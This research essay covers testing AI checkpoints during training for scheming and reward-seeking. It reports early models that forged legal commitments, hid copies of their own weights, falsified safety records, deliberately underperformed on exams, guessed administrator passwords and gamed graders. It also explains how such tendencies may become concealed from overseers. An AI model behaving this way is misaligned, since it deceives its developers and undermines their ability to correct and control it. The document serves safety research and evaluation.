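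The early checkpoint also schemed more elaborately than previous models. In the most extreme transcript, the agent worked for a farming company and tried to protect an animal welfare policy. It forged a legal commitment with the signatures of regulators and shareholders, wrote a false press release, hid copies of its own model file and set up programs to restore its preferred settings. The plan would probably have failed even inside the test because one of the programs was misconfigured.

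Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this checkpoint, either internally or externally. It did not think the model was capable of causing a catastrophe, but the model's rates of deception were much higher than those of any model Apollo had tested before. Apollo later wrote that it was still unsure whether this advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards Anthropic planned, and it had difficulty extrapolating from artificial scenarios to ordinary use.

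Apollo has since suggested a more precise wording: everyday users were likely to encounter some deception, and Anthropic should investigate the cause and do more safety training before deployment. This wording fits the evidence better, because a developer can learn from an early checkpoint what to investigate even when later training will change the model.

The checkpoint's scheming rate roughly predicted the released model's rate with the strong prompt, but was about twice as high without it. This comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints, and Apollo does not describe the training between them, so safety training may not be the only cause of the released model's lower rate.

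### Repair or concealment

Training that lowers the rate of scheming in tests may have repaired the disposition or taught the model to hide it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares the second possibility to a stock trader who breaks the law but hides it so well that he looks as honest as a law-abiding trader. A lower rate is about equally likely in either case, so we cannot tell from the rate alone which one happened.

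Other observations could be more informative:

| Observation | If training repaired the disposition | If the model learned to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test | Falls about as much as in tests | Falls less, or not at all |
| Response to a new belief that graders reward deception | Changes little | Becomes more deceptive |
| Internal signs of reasoning about graders | Fade along with written reasoning about them | Remain after the written reasoning disappears |

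None of these observations would be conclusive, and training could repair a disposition in some situations while hiding it in others.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an experiment, conducted with OpenAI, that is relevant to the first row. The researchers trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to consult written rules before acting. The most important rule forbids covert actions, which are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort information relevant to the task. Training covered a narrow range of situations in which the model could secretly break a rule. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 scenarios.

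| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but the models also wrote more often that someone might be testing them. Removing such remarks from o3's reasoning made covert actions more common, and inserting them made covert actions rarer.

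Written awareness of being tested can explain only part of the improvement, however. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of samples. Even if every one of those samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would account for only 4.5 points of the 12.6-percentage-point drop in the rate. The rest must come from a real change in disposition or from awareness that the model did not write down, and the figures don't show how much comes from each.

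OpenAI also tested the training on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where the rate of deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. Concealment would produce a weaker effect in realistic conversations, but the two results are not directly comparable because these conversations mostly involve simpler deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and OpenAI measured it differently.

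In a further experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor, which they called GPT-5, and then applied the anti-scheming training. The resulting model usually followed the rules, but a deliberate search still found cases in which it broke them to pursue its hidden goal. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the goal. An early checkpoint could give a developer a similar clue about a goal that arose by accident. The experiment may understate the difficulty, because the model did not try to resist the training.

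### Changes during o3's reinforcement learning

Test awareness had already begun to increase before the anti-scheming training. In the same study, Apollo Research compared an early and a late checkpoint from an OpenAI run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, without any safety training. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one.

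OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines this run more closely. Metagaming is their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to repair a program might reason about whether hidden tests would catch a shortcut. Metagaming increased on safety tests and on difficult engineering tasks. On one safety test, the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase there was not due to longer reasoning.

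The run was part of o3's training, so the researchers could compare its late checkpoint with the released o3, which had also had safety training:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying safety records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Failing an exam on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
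| Claiming to have solved an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

In the first test, an agent records values above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to alter them. The late checkpoint nearly always altered them, and the released model almost never did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that o3 may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. They say they cannot yet distinguish between these explanations.

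On the exam test, the late checkpoint deliberately underperformed in only 1.7% of samples, while the released model did so in 10.8%. The checkpoint's result would therefore have been falsely reassuring. A fault can become more common after the last checkpoint before safety training, even when that checkpoint is already a capable agent.

Comparing the written reasoning of different checkpoints also requires care. As training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it. A search for "grader" or "test" would miss these remarks, and the researchers found them only by reading many transcripts. Readers may still disagree about what the remarks mean. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a response to the study, expresses doubt that the study's transcripts show metagaming.

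### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to motives, so a better test would change a model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with checkpoints from the same o3 run. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model does what it believes its grader rewards. Their method has three steps:

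1. Write thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
2. Train one copy of the checkpoint on each set. The documents describe only what the authorities want, so the copies have no examples of an AI's behaviour to imitate.
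3. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they choose the behaviour in question.

Write R(G₊, D₋) for the rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the developer opposes it, and R(G₋, D₊) for the rate when their preferences are reversed. The measure is then

R(G₊, D₋) − R(G₋, D₊).

A positive result means the model follows the grader more than the developer. The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants, because a well-meaning model might otherwise assume they are the same.

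In the most relevant test, a programming agent has to promise its supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needs that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

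When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did. A tester who ran only that version of the test would have concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model more honest, but the other version shows that the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would be rewarded. Tests of whether the model would falsify records showed a similar pattern.

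They also used harmless preferences, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints and 14 programming tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The outcomes of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the grader's influence probably did not grow just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents.

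To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the company's leadership. The method usually identified which of these a copy had been trained to please. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

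The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the documents failed to change that model's beliefs.

Running the same test on the released o3 could help OpenAI tell whether safety training repaired the model or only concealed the problem. If training repaired it, the 78-point difference should shrink substantially. If the difference remained even though the model did well on ordinary tests, its good behaviour would still depend on what it expected graders to reward.

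### What developers report about their checkpoints

Developers test intermediate checkpoints themselves but report only part of what they find. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8*, from May 2026, describes tests throughout post-training, but its results come from the final version unless otherwise noted. To judge dangerous capabilities, Anthropic generally evaluates several checkpoints and considers the trend during training as well as the release candidates.

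The card also describes misbehaviour by earlier checkpoints. One tried to guess a computer's administrator password, and another changed a setting so that a testing program would run its command with administrator rights. These are single cases from internal use, so they are more useful for designing tests of the released model than for estimating how often it would do such things.

Anthropic also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, and researchers read a selection. In about 0.1% of the episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about how to satisfy a grader at the expense of the task's purpose. It sometimes gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, because it expected the grader to accept that answer. Anthropic calls the growth of such reasoning about graders the most concerning trend in the model's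 training.

Despite this trend, Opus 4.8 misled users less and took fewer reckless actions than its predecessor. This could be a real improvement, or the model could have become better at predicting how graders would score it. Claude Mythos Preview, another model that Anthropic had review a draft of the assessment, wrote that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

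Some of this activity probably doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activations and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. This figure covers a broader category than the 0.1% above, so the two are not directly comparable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the assessment for relying on written reasoning and for using judges largely from the same family of models.

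Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was influencing its behavior. Developers can measure this representation at each checkpoint, even when the written reasoning looks harmless.

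### Outside assessment of a training run

In July 2026, Apollo Research called for independent organisations to assess training runs as a standard part of safety work on the most advanced models. It argues that scheming may be easier to find midway through post-training than at the end. To pass every final test, a scheming model would need to judge well when to scheme, and its reasoning would have to be impossible for anyone to understand. Apollo expects both the judgement and the opaque reasoning to develop gradually.

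At first, a model would probably have to work out its strategy in writing, because it had not yet practised it. It would also misjudge what its overseers could detect, and so would sometimes misbehave while they were watching. Later training could remove this evidence in several ways:

- Penalties for the misbehaviour that overseers catch could make the model more cautious about when to misbehave.
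- Pressure to reason briefly could remove steps that the model no longer needs to write out.
- Training for polite and harmless answers could also soften the wording of its reasoning.
- Developers who notice alarming reasoning could train the model on more acceptable examples.

Apollo thinks scheming, if it arises, would more likely than not be visible during training and much harder to detect afterwards. The o3 results offer some support: written reasoning about graders increased during reinforcement learning, then nearly disappeared on one test. But nobody has yet observed a production model that schemes consistently towards a long-term goal, so the central claim remains untested.

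The argument also depends on where scheming comes from. Apollo considers long reinforcement learning the most plausible source. It thinks scheming is unlikely to arise in pretraining, and if it did, would not expect anyone to detect it during training with current methods. Its argument therefore supports testing checkpoints from post-training, but gives little reason to search a base model for hidden scheming.

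Apollo proposes three levels of access for outside assessors:

| Level | What assessors see | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and reasoning from intermediate checkpoints | Whether a worrying tendency appears and later disappears |
| Data inspection | Training examples, reinforcement learning tasks, scoring rules and the model's attempts | Whether training actually rewarded that tendency |
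| Process review | A record of what the developer noticed and how it responded | Whether repeated changes could have removed warning signs without removing their cause |

The last level addresses a problem that checkpoints and data might not reveal. A developer might see deceptive reasoning, add some training data, test again, and repeat this until the reasoning looks harmless. Each change may be sensible, but together they amount to training against the warning sign. The sign may then disappear even if the model's disposition hasn't changed, as in MacDermott's example.

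Secrecy is the main practical obstacle, because even a short description of a training method can be valuable to a competitor. Assessors could work on the developer's computers and start with an old training run. The developer could also run the assessors' tests itself and send them the results, which would expose less but make it harder for the assessors to follow up on anything unexpected. Most of this work could happen while training continued, so it need not delay a release.

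One objection to using early checkpoints as evidence is that only the released model can affect the public, so an early checkpoint's insults don't matter if the released model doesn't insult users. The objection is good when testers can easily provoke the behaviour, because they can check the released model directly.

It is weaker when a property is hard to elicit in the finished model but leaves evidence during training. Suppose someone secretly trains a model to favour one company whenever a certain phrase appears. Testers are unlikely to guess the phrase, but it would probably appear in the training data. Scheming could be similar if a model learned to misbehave only in situations that testers can't imitate convincingly.

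To illustrate how much the record of a training run might add, suppose that 10% of models scheme, and that a check during training finds signs of scheming in 60% of those and 5% of the others. A clean record would lower the probability that a model schemes from 10% to about 4.5%, while a warning would raise it to about 57%. If schemers pass a final test almost as often as other models, the result could barely change either figure. After a warning, the developer would still need to know whether later training had fixed the fault, so a warning should lead to tests that can distinguish a model that has been fixed from one that is hiding the fault.

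### Dispositions that appear late

An early checkpoint can't show a disposition that later training creates. In the promise-breaking test, the early o3 checkpoint responded only moderately to beliefs about the grader. Someone who tested no later checkpoint would have greatly underestimated how sensitive the model would become to those beliefs.

A checkpoint may also lack the ability to act on an inclination. An agent can scheme in Apollo Research's replacement test only if it notices the threat, finds the right files and plans several steps. Apollo found that more capable models schemed more on average, although the results varied widely and some newer models schemed less on particular tests. A weak checkpoint that never schemes might have no inclination to scheme, or might not see the opportunity.

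Comparing strong and weak prompts can help separate a checkpoint's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so. If it schemes when told that nothing but the goal matters, it is able to scheme, so a low rate without that pressure is some evidence about its inclination. If it never schemes even under the strong prompt, the low rate without pressure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to scheme or strongly unwilling.

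Further training after safety training may also change a model's dispositions. Apollo Research found that when o4-mini had more capabilities training after its anti-scheming training, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model also began to treat the rules as slightly less binding. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI researchers who saw reasoning about reward increase when they gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, though they had not studied this in depth.

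A developer would therefore need to test checkpoints from several stages of training, including after any late capabilities training. This would also help locate the cause of a new disposition. If the disposition appears in one checkpoint but not in the one before it, assessors can begin with the training data used between them. This is much less material than the data for the whole run, and sharing it exposes fewer of the developer's secrets.
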